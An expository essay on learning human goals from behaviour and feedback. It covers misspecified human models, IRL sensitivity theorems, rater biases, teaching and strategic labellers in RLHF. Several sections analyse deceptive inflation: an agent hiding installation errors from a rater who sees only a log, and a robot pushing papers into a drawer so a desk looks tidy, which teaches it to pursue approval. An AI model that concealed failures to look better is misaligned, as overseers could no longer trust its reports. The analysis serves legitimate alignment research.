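A learner can have the intended goal on its list of candidates and still settle on another one. In word learning, the target meaning has to come to mind more often than any single rival. Similarly, the intended goal has to predict the person's behaviour better than its rivals do, averaged over many episodes. Whether it does depends on the learner's model of the person, which is never exactly right.

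### Errors that average out and errors that add up

Suppose a man has lunch every day at a canteen that offers salad and cake. He wants salad and picks it 70% of the time, but slips at random and picks cake the other 30%. A learner that assumes people take what they want 70% of the time will soon infer that he wants salad. Each salad multiplies the odds that he wants salad by 7/3, and each cake divides them by 7/3. After 100 lunches with 70 salads, the odds are (7/3)^(70 − 30), or about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

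Now suppose he wants salad just as much, but the cake stands next to the till and he gives in 70% of the time. The learner makes the same assumption as before. After 100 lunches in which he eats cake 70 times, it gives odds of about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1 that he wants cake, and another 100 such lunches would square those odds.

Random errors only slow the learner down. If the man picked salad 55% of the time, there would be about a 13% chance that he had picked cake more often after 100 lunches, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000. But if he makes the same error at more than half of his lunches, more data makes the learner surer of the wrong answer.

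The model "wants cake, and takes it 70% of the time" predicts exactly what the man does, so by Berk's theorem the learner settles on it. Comparing predictions with what happens can expose a bad model, but here it reveals no error because the predictions are correct. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that a model can predict observed behavior accurately and still be wrong about the preferences behind it.

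More varied evidence would help if it included choices made under different levels of temptation. Suppose the man sometimes orders lunch the day before, and chooses salad 80% of the time when he does. On average, each advance order moves the learner's log-odds towards salad by 0.6 × ln(7/3), and each choice at the till moves them towards cake by 0.4 × ln(7/3). So the learner favours salad in the long run only if more than 40% of the choices are advance orders. The learner could also tell from the difference between the two settings that its model is wrong, because a fixed preference with a fixed error rate can't produce 80% salad in one and 30% in the other.

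Much smaller biases have the same effect when there is enough data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers people whose judgements of chatbot answers shift with their state at the time. Suppose raters would otherwise find two answers equally good, but 30% of the labels come from raters who are 10 percentage points more likely to choose the first. The first answer is then chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%, and a reward model that fits these labels scores it ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points, above the second. With about 1,500 labels, the first answer has a 99% chance of being chosen more often than the second. The shift is small for one pair, but the reward model may learn to reward whatever feature the favoured answers share.

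Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that sees only part of each situation and fills in the rest with an imperfect model. They prove an error bound with one term for random errors in people's comparisons and another for errors in the model. The first term shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, but the second remains until somebody improves the model.

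### Which errors leave the best policy intact

Many methods assume the Boltzmann model, in which people choose actions by a formula like Bradley and Terry's. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from this model a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes it still finds the best action in every situation if the person takes that action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The guarantee fails if the person doesn't, as with the man at the till. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour doesn't have this tolerance for mistakes.

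A wrong noise level does even less harm. If β is really 2 and the learner assumes it is 1, every difference in value looks twice as large as it is, but the learner still ranks all policies correctly. The scale can matter for other purposes, such as adding up several people's goals, where the learner would mistake a careful chooser for someone with strong preferences. Villin and colleagues do take the scale into account, and show that the demonstrator's apparent shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the assumed noise level, so halving the error cuts that limit to a quarter.

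### Small errors with large effects

Other errors can be far more damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 they are almost unrelated. Most pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5.

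Their first negative result concerns small changes in the observed behaviour, which could come from a slightly wrong model or too few observations. If a model of the person is continuous, meaning that small changes to the reward produce small changes in behaviour, it cannot guarantee a distance below 1, however small the change in the observed behaviour.

People with opposite goals can behave almost identically. With β equal to 1, someone who values salad 0.01 points above cake picks salad 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste picks it 49.75% of the time, a difference of half a percentage point.

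This seems harmless because neither person cares much about lunch, and Skalse and Abate agree that rewards so close to zero are unlikely. But they prove that requiring every reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't help. A goal could meet that requirement by giving 10 points for any lunch and an extra 0.01 for salad, and the choice would still barely matter. It would help to know that the man values one dish at least 1 point above the other. He would then pick salad either at least 73% of the time or at most 27%, and a small change couldn't make one look like the other.

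Suppose the woman who tidies her desk has a discount rate of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. If the learner knows that leaving a messy desk as it is and messing up a tidy one both earn nothing, the mistake has little effect on what it infers. It gets −0.98 points for tidying and 1.02 for keeping the desk tidy, instead of −1 and 1.

A learner that allows any reward function can go badly wrong because it can't rule out potential shaping at the rate it assumes. The following reward function also fits her behaviour exactly at a rate of 0.89.

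| Action | True reward | A reward that fits at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a messy desk | −1 | 177.02 |
| Leave a messy desk | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a tidy desk tidy | 1 | −20.98 |
| Mess up a tidy desk | 0 | −200 |

At the true discount rate of 0.9, the large numbers no longer cancel, and each step that ends with a tidy desk in effect loses an extra 2 points. A robot that planned with this reward at 0.9 would mess up a tidy desk and leave it messy. If the assumed rate were 0.895, doubling the shaping would cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can leave the learner with a reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

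If the robot stayed in the same office and planned with the same wrong rate, the two mistakes would cancel, and it would prefer the actions the woman takes most often. The danger comes from using the inferred reward with a corrected rate or in another environment.

The same is true of errors about what actions do. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a step to the right on a slippery grid leads straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One goal might give 1 point for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If the rewards for the other directions match in the same way, the two goals produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first goal rewards moving right and the second penalises it. If the rewards were more extreme, as in the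 filing example, even a slight difference between the grids would be enough to have this effect.

These theorems describe worst cases, so a single bad pair of reward functions can defeat a guarantee. The theorems also allow almost any reward function, including ones nobody would propose for a desk. Skalse and Abate point out that some restrictions remove the problem. For example, if a goal rewards only one kind of step, a wrong discount rate doesn't change which policy is best. Their distance is also strict, because it compares the order of all policies, including terrible ones. They defend it because a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, but they accept that other measures might give weaker guarantees.

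### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they also found a bad case. For tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a throttle, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but favors the exact settings in the data, which can make the learner's estimate very wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to match the recorded actions.

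Their main result concerns a reward function described by a set of weights. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it.

c is larger when the probability of an action responds more sharply to the weights. The assumption requires, among other things, that if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive again. If the assumption holds, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion as the model improves.

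Suppose the man at the canteen values salad 0.85 points above cake, but seeing the cake adds 1.7 points to its appeal at that moment. With β equal to 1, he takes cake 70% of the time. A learner that ignores the temptation concludes that he values cake 0.85 points above salad. The relative entropy is large here, at about 0.34 nats per choice, so the bound doesn't rule out this mistake. If the learner allows 0.85 points for temptation, it concludes that he is indifferent, and if it allows 1.3, it concludes that he values salad 0.45 points above cake. It ranks the two correctly if it accounts for more than half of the temptation.

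Hong and colleagues also give upper bounds on the effect of particular mistakes, such as a wrong discount rate. These bounds can be loose. For the woman's desk, with discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula gives an upper bound of 3.6 nats on the relative entropy, but the actual value is below 0.001.

They tested the relationship in simulations and with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the player wanted to land. But the unknown goal in each experiment was a single number, so the tests provide little evidence about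 goals with many independent parts.

Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give an intuition for it, but they also describe a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could be catastrophic. Skalse and Abate also object that the bound assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Their third objection is that the bound measures the distance between weights, and two tiny rewards can have nearly equal weights but opposite meanings.

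Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what the learner knows beforehand. In the desk example, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changed each inferred reward by 0.02 points when two zeros were known, but could reverse the robot's behaviour when they were not. A good model of the person is therefore most useful to a learner that already knows the goal's rough form.

### Estimating people's biases

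A learner can reduce systematic error by estimating the person's bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. A driver who sometimes overlooks ice might cross one icy patch and avoid the next. A learner that assumed the driver noticed everything might conclude that the driver doesn't mind skidding.

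The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and observed each one on 125 drives. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The model penalizes hitting a parked car so heavily that drivers usually pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom shows. The learner was given the drivers' goal and had to infer only their biases, which avoids the problem of separating a planner from a reward.

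Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases never show in a person's choices. Suppose a woman tries several restaurants and gradually learns which she prefers, but remembers half of her bad meals as good. A restaurant that serves good meals 60% of the time then seems to her to serve them 80% of the time. An unbiased woman in a town where the restaurant really serves good meals 80% of the time would be exactly as likely as she is to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only where they eat can only guess which of them is biased.

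An observer who can interfere may be able to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more they expect good ones. The observer makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. This test can miss a fixed bias. For example, a diner who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one would give up on a restaurant just as an unbiased person does.

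*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model in chatbot training to estimate how likely each preference label is to reflect a cognitive bias. The reward model then adjusts how much that label counts. The language model sometimes gets the direction of a bias wrong, so the researchers correct it with 20 human-annotated examples for each kind of bias. Giving biased labels less weight limits the damage, but doesn't by itself reveal what the person wants. If the learner gave each of the man's choices at the till a tenth of its usual weight, 100 lunches would still favour cake by about 30 to 1. The learner would favour salad only if other evidence, such as his advance orders, outweighed those choices.

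Some mistakes fade as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning a task. It uses weaker assumptions in place of the assumption that the person already makes near-optimal choices.

### Approval as a rival goal

The person's systematic errors count as evidence for rival goals that predict them, an important example being "do what the person will approve of". Suppose a household robot tidies the woman's desk and she approves or disapproves, giving the answer she means to give 90% of the time. Sometimes the robot pushes the papers into a drawer, and she approves because the desk looks tidy. The table shows how likely she is to approve, what a learner would expect if it assumed she always judged the desk's true state, and what it would expect if it assumed she judged only the desk's appearance.

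| What happens | She approves | Expected if she judges the true state | Expected if she judges appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desk is tidy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The desk is visibly messy | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Papers are in the drawer and she doesn't look | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Papers are in the drawer and she looks | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the goals predict her answers equally well. Each episode in the third row favours "looks tidy" by an average of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. If she never opens the drawer, no kind of episode favours the intended goal, so a strong initial ranking only delays the learner's shift to "looks tidy". If the learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the intended goal, and one episode in 100 involves hidden papers, the odds will on average be even after about 790 episodes and will then favour "looks tidy".

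The learner can stop the rival goal from gaining probability by correcting its model of the person. If it assumes that she wants a tidy desk but judges by what she can see, the intended goal also predicts that she will approve when the papers are in the drawer. Her approvals are then equally likely under both goals, so they don't change the odds between them.

The general rival goal, "do what she will approve of, whatever she has seen", is harder to rule out. It fits every approval and disapproval at least as well as the intended goal does, including her disapproval in the last row of the table, because it concerns only her approval. The two goals recommend the same actions as long as the robot can't make its work look better than it is, so the difference may not appear until the robot becomes more capable.

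### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training on human comparisons produces when people don't see everything the system does. A rater forms beliefs about what happened from what they can see, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under those beliefs. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore produces a system that maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater, provided that comparisons are unlimited and each situation always looks the same to the rater.

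In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −8, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and successes look the same whether or not the agent hides errors.

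If the log contains nothing about the software, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. A hidden failure therefore appears to be worth −2 points.

| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |

Training on this rater's judgements favours hiding errors. With these numbers, the rater would have to suspect a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time for training to favour showing errors.

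Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent produces a long log, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, a silent success worth 10 points looks as if it were worth 1. The agent then learns to produce the log even though this makes the result worse. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not the best-looking one, the best-looking policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

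The researchers then consider a learner that knows exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. Even then, some ambiguity can remain. In the example with hidden errors, the rater can't tell whether the agent used the hiding instruction in a successful installation. The learner can therefore infer from her choices only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, 10 points for each fits her choices as well as −90 for an ordinary success and 110 for one with the hiding instruction. A system that learned the second pair of values would hide errors even though its model of the rater was correct.

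In the long-log example, the rater's choices determine the values of all outcomes up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that when this is true, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. They also simulated four cases in which standard training failed. A learner with the correct model of the rater found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. Real raters are harder to model, because people's beliefs differ and don't cover every detail of a computer's state.

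### Telling the two goals apart

Judgements based on a full view can separate "is tidy" from "looks tidy". Each time the woman opens the drawer and finds papers, her answer favours the intended goal by about 1.76 nats on average. If the learner assumes that she always knows the true state of the desk, the unchecked episodes still favour "looks tidy", and she would have to check more than half of the episodes with hidden papers to outweigh them. If the learner knows which answers followed a check and which relied on appearance, the unchecked episodes favour neither goal. Checking one episode in ten at random would then take the learner from even odds to 99 to 1 in about 2,600 episodes on average, and she could get there much faster by checking the suspicious ones.

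Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on a full view, which are hard to obtain, with many easier ones based on a partial view. People could also ask the system what it did, but this helps only if its answers reflect the information it has. Lang and colleagues describe getting such answers as an unsolved problem.

Letting her see everything doesn't rule out the general rival hypothesis, "do what she will approve of, whatever she has seen", because it also predicts her informed answers. Evidence against it has to come from something other than her approvals, such as what she does before giving them. If she opens the drawer although the desk looks fine, or asks for logs that include the failures, she is making an effort to find reasons to disapprove. She has a reason to do this if she wants a tidy desk, but not if she only wants to approve.

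## Feedback given to teach and feedback given to steer

So far the woman at the desk has mostly acted without thinking about what the robot would learn from her. Someone who knows a learner is watching can choose her actions and answers to teach it, as speakers choose words to help listeners understand. In the power-law example of word learning, the learner needed about 460 uses of a word, mostly because it had to wait for one in which the top rival didn't come to mind. A speaker who can guess what the learner is thinking can supply such a use immediately. But people also give feedback to get their way, and a learner that takes this feedback at face value can serve one person at everyone else's expense.

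### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching and learning as a game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both therefore benefit when the person teaches the reward function and the robot learns it. If the robot learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for her rather than coming to want coffee itself.

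In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she thought only of her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to choose this way would conclude from the two staples that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9.

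If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. If a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, the combined output is worth 92(1 − θ) when she makes two staples, 92θ when she makes two paperclips, and 51 when she makes one of each. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. In that range, an expert's normal behaviour is not the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects her to act as an expert.

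Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. A person who only wanted points went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest, whereas a teacher also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that had watched a teacher lost less reward afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to make a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the person, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish goals that share the same best route.

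A person can sometimes teach a robot best by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the person waits one turn because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

These solutions assume that the person and the robot follow matching plans, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, designers can program only the robot.

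### Examples that rule out rivals

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher and a learner who reason about each other. The teacher chooses an example d to convey a hypothesis h with probability

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α,

and the learner updates its beliefs by

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(h) is the learner's prior. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours convincing examples. When α is 0, she picks at random among the examples that fit, and at very high values she always picks the most convincing one. Each formula depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, then what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeat until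 the answers stop changing.

Suppose the woman wants a stack of papers off the desk, in the tray, or in the tray in date order. She can shred them, drop them in the tray unsorted, or file them in the tray by date. If she isn't teaching, she is equally likely to take any action that satisfies her goal. The table shows what a learner that initially considers the three goals equally likely would conclude from seeing her act once.

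| What she does | Wants them off the desk | Wants them in the tray | Wants them in date order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreds them | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drops them in the tray | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Files them by date | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Suppose she wants the papers in the tray. Half the time she will happen to file them by date, and the learner will think date order is her most likely goal. The other half of the time, the learner will still think there is a 40% chance that she only wants a clear desk. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the tray goal over the clear-desk goal by only 1.5, so the learner needs about 12 demonstrations to be 99% sure that she wants the papers in the tray.

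If she is teaching, she can look down the column for her goal and pick the action that makes the learner surest of it. She would shred the papers if she wanted only a clear desk, drop them in the tray if she only wanted them there, and file them by date if the order mattered. A learner that knows she always does this is certain of her goal after one demonstration. If she only leans towards the better examples, with α equal to 1, a learner that expects this is 73% sure of her goal, instead of 60%, after seeing unsorted papers in the tray. Further rounds of reasoning raise the figure towards 100%.

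Well-chosen examples can also pick out one of infinitely many hypotheses. In an experiment by Shafto and colleagues, a teacher had to convey a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. Two points at opposite corners are enough if the learner assumes they are corners. If the points were placed at random inside the rectangle, it would take 38 for the tightest rectangle around them to cover 90% of the true one on average. Eighteen students played the teacher and marked two points for each rectangle. After an adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were near the boundary. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners.

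More episodes help a learner whose teacher works out what the learner believes after each example and chooses the next one accordingly. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) prove that this learner's probability for the target approaches 1 if the list of hypotheses is finite and the teacher knows the learner's starting beliefs. In their simulations, learning was usually faster with this teacher than with random examples. With 18 or more hypotheses and an equal number of possible examples, teaching gave a higher average long-run rate of learning in all 100 million random problems of each size.

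### What people do when they show

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people teach like this without being told how. Participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach a given goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. For some goals, one route began with moves that would also have suited a different goal, and another did not. Participants who were showing a partner the goal took the more revealing route about 61% of the time, compared with 35% for those who only had to reach it.

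A second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either harmless or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were showing the rewards walked over more kinds of harmless tile than people only trying to score. They also looped back more, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program that did not model teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from the routes meant to show them than from the routes meant only to score.

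In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed 464 routes from the coloured-tile task to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Seeing a route that someone had meant as a demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Knowing that the person was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the better evidence in the demonstrations.

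### When the learner misreads the lesson

A learner that assumes a person is teaching can draw the wrong conclusion when the person is only pursuing their own goals. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may cross the grass. Someone who may walk anywhere uses the grass about half the time, but someone teaching that the grass is allowed always walks on it. A robot that assumes it is being taught therefore treats a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden.

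More episodes can make this mistake worse. Suppose the robot expects a teacher to use the grass 95% of the time if it is allowed, and 10% of the time by accident if it isn't. A person who isn't teaching, and uses the grass half the time, changes the robot's log-odds that the grass is allowed by an average of

0.5 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.5 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ −0.32

per walk. After about 14 walks, the robot typically gives odds of 99 to 1 that the grass is forbidden. Now suppose the mistake is the other way round. The robot expects ordinary walking, with the grass used half the time if it is allowed, but the person is teaching and uses it 95% of the time. Each walk then adds about 1.5 in favour of the right answer, so more episodes help.

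Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these two mistakes. Let H₀ be a person who simply acts on her goal and H₁ a person who teaches. Let R₀ be a robot that expects H₀ and R₁ a robot that expects H₁, and let U be the payoff that the person and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle one holds because H₁ has adapted her behaviour to teach R₀, so she does at least as well with that robot as H₀ does. A robot that wrongly expects to be taught therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour.

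The theorem doesn't determine which robot to build, because wrongly expecting a lesson happens with people who aren't teaching, while failing to expect one happens with people who are. Suppose a robot that expects a lesson gets a payoff of 1 with teachers and 0.45 with everyone else, and a robot that doesn't gets 0.6 and 0.5. Expecting a lesson would then gain 0.4 with teachers and lose only 0.05 with everyone else.

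The case for the more literal robot rests mainly on data from people. Milli and Dragan ran both robots on routes from the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that expected lessons did worse than the literal one with people who weren't teaching and slightly worse with people who were, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of the people who were supposed to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of ordinary behaviour. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected lessons fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This fall is too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in other ways.

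A more accurate model of teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals. In their example, the worse predictor infers goals better because its error happens to cancel out a wrong assumption about how common each goal is.

Teachers can also misjudge the learner. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, a teacher who thinks the learner is convinced starts picking examples at random. If the learner still treats them as lessons, it gradually becomes certain of one hypothesis without becoming more accurate. A learner that was 90% sure of the target when the teacher switched ends up certain of the target 90% of the time and certain of a rival otherwise. From simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang and colleagues conjecture that small misjudgements cause proportionally small failure rates. For example,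 if the teacher thinks the learner starts with a 25% belief in the target, and her estimate of its beliefs is off by 0.02, the learner should fail at most 8% of the time.

### Answers meant to get a result

Teachers want the learner to find the true goal, but when several people train one system, each may want it to learn their own goal. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who compare outputs for a system that should maximise their average reward. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and a labeller can answer as if their weights were different.

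Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about brevity. Version A of a chatbot scores 0.5 on both, and version B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both people answer honestly, the system picks version A because it has the higher total, and each of them gets 0.5. But Ana can answer as if she disliked brevity as much as she likes detail. Version A then seems to be worth 0 to her and 0.5 to Ben, and version B 0.75 to her and 0 to Ben, so the system picks B and Ana gets 0.75.

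A single labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose Chris joins them, and Ben and Chris each get 1 point for every point of accuracy, while Ana cares only about mentions of her employer. Version A scores 10 on accuracy, so it is worth 20 points in total. Version B scores 0.01 on mentions of Ana's employer and 10.01 on emoji, which nobody cares about, so it is worth 0.01. If the system allows weights of up to 2, Ana can pretend to care only about emoji, with a weight of 2, and version B then appears to be worth 20.02. The system picks B, so Ana gains 0.01 while Ben and Chris lose 10 points each. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can cause this kind of loss in an existing method, however many others are honest.

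Ana can exaggerate her preferences without stating a weight by choosing unusually consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β equal to 1, if she picks an answer 98% of the time instead of 73%, she appears to value it almost 4 points more than the alternative instead of 1 point more. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of these false weights more precise.

### The price of a strategyproof method

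A learning method is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, limits such methods. If a voting rule is strategyproof and can elect at least three different options, the same voter must always decide the result. Allan Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must be a random mix of rules that each either depend on one voter or choose between two fixed options.

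Kleine Buening and colleagues turn every vote into a preference-learning problem. A strategyproof learning method would therefore also give a strategyproof voting rule, so strategyproof learning has the same limits as strategyproof voting. The table shows a hard case with three labellers.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
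| Chris's favourite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Compromise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Always following Ana achieves an average of 0.33, and so does following a labeller chosen at random. A method restricted to two fixed options could achieve 0.99 if one of them were the compromise, but when many other options could have been the compromise, a fixed pair usually won't include it. In the worst case, a strategyproof method falls about 0.66 short of the best average, and this shortfall approaches 2/3 as the compromise's value approaches 1.

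With k labellers, the worst-case shortfall is at least (k − 1)/k on this scale, so the method may achieve only 1/k of the best average, or a hundredth with 100 labellers. Unlimited comparisons don't help, because the method would do just as badly given everyone's exact preferences.

Nobody in this example has much reason to lie, since the compromise is nearly everyone's favourite. The method does badly because the rules that prevent lying in other cases also prevent it from choosing the compromise here. The theorem depends on those other cases being possible, so a method can do better if some patterns of preference are impossible.

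### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chris give an informal tone weights of −1, 0.5 and 3. The median is 0.5, so the system uses an informal tone, as Ben and Chris want. Ana would prefer a formal tone, but the median stays at 0.5 even if she claims a weight of −100. If the method used the average instead, which is 0.83, she could make the result negative by claiming −4.

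This works only if the system can set each feature to any value in its range, regardless of the others. The best policy then sets each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative, so a lie about one feature can't affect another. Chatbots will often fail to meet this condition, because more detailed answers are usually longer.

The comparisons must also be varied enough to show what each labeller thinks of every policy the system might adopt, because a labeller who lies could push the system towards any of them. A learner that only has to find a good policy usually needs good evidence about just the best one.

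If the system knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no labeller could gain by lying under these conditions. In practice it has to estimate them, and an error might give a median the wrong sign. The method allows for this by judging each policy by the least favourable weights that are consistent with the data. The most a labeller can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. But part of the limit on the system's own loss also grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubled, each labeller would have to make four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

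The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. According to the paper's bound, the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as more labellers take part. This holds only if the population's median and average are equal, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of people give an informal tone a weight of 0.5 and 40% give it −5. The average is −1.7, but with enough labellers the median will almost certainly be 0.5, and the system will keep using a tone that is bad for the group overall.

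### Paying for influence

Payments are another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because people then care about money as well as the system's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several research groups have adapted Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a standard kind of payment scheme, to preference learning. In the basic scheme, each person pays what their report costs the others. Suppose three labellers value two versions of a chatbot as follows, in dollars.

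| | Ana | Ben | Chris | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Version B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, the system picks version A. Without Ben's report it would have picked B, which is worth $4 to Ana and Chris, while A is worth $2 to them, so Ben pays the $2 difference. By the same reasoning, Chris pays $1. Ana's report changes nothing, so she pays nothing. If she claimed that B was worth $6 to her, the system would pick B, but she would have to pay the $5 that Ben and Chris would lose together, and B is worth only $4 to her.

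The system therefore picks the version with the highest total value and avoids the loss that the theorem shows is unavoidable without payments. Unlike the median rule, this scheme accounts for how strongly people feel and doesn't need independent features. Because the answers are honest, more comparisons also give better estimates of what each version is worth.

However, the scheme requires everyone to express their values in money, which gives more influence to people who can afford to pay. It also charges labellers for affecting the result, although they usually expect to be paid for their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Asking for dollar amounts without collecting them, as Whitfill and Slocum did, would give no protection if people knew their answers would shape the system.

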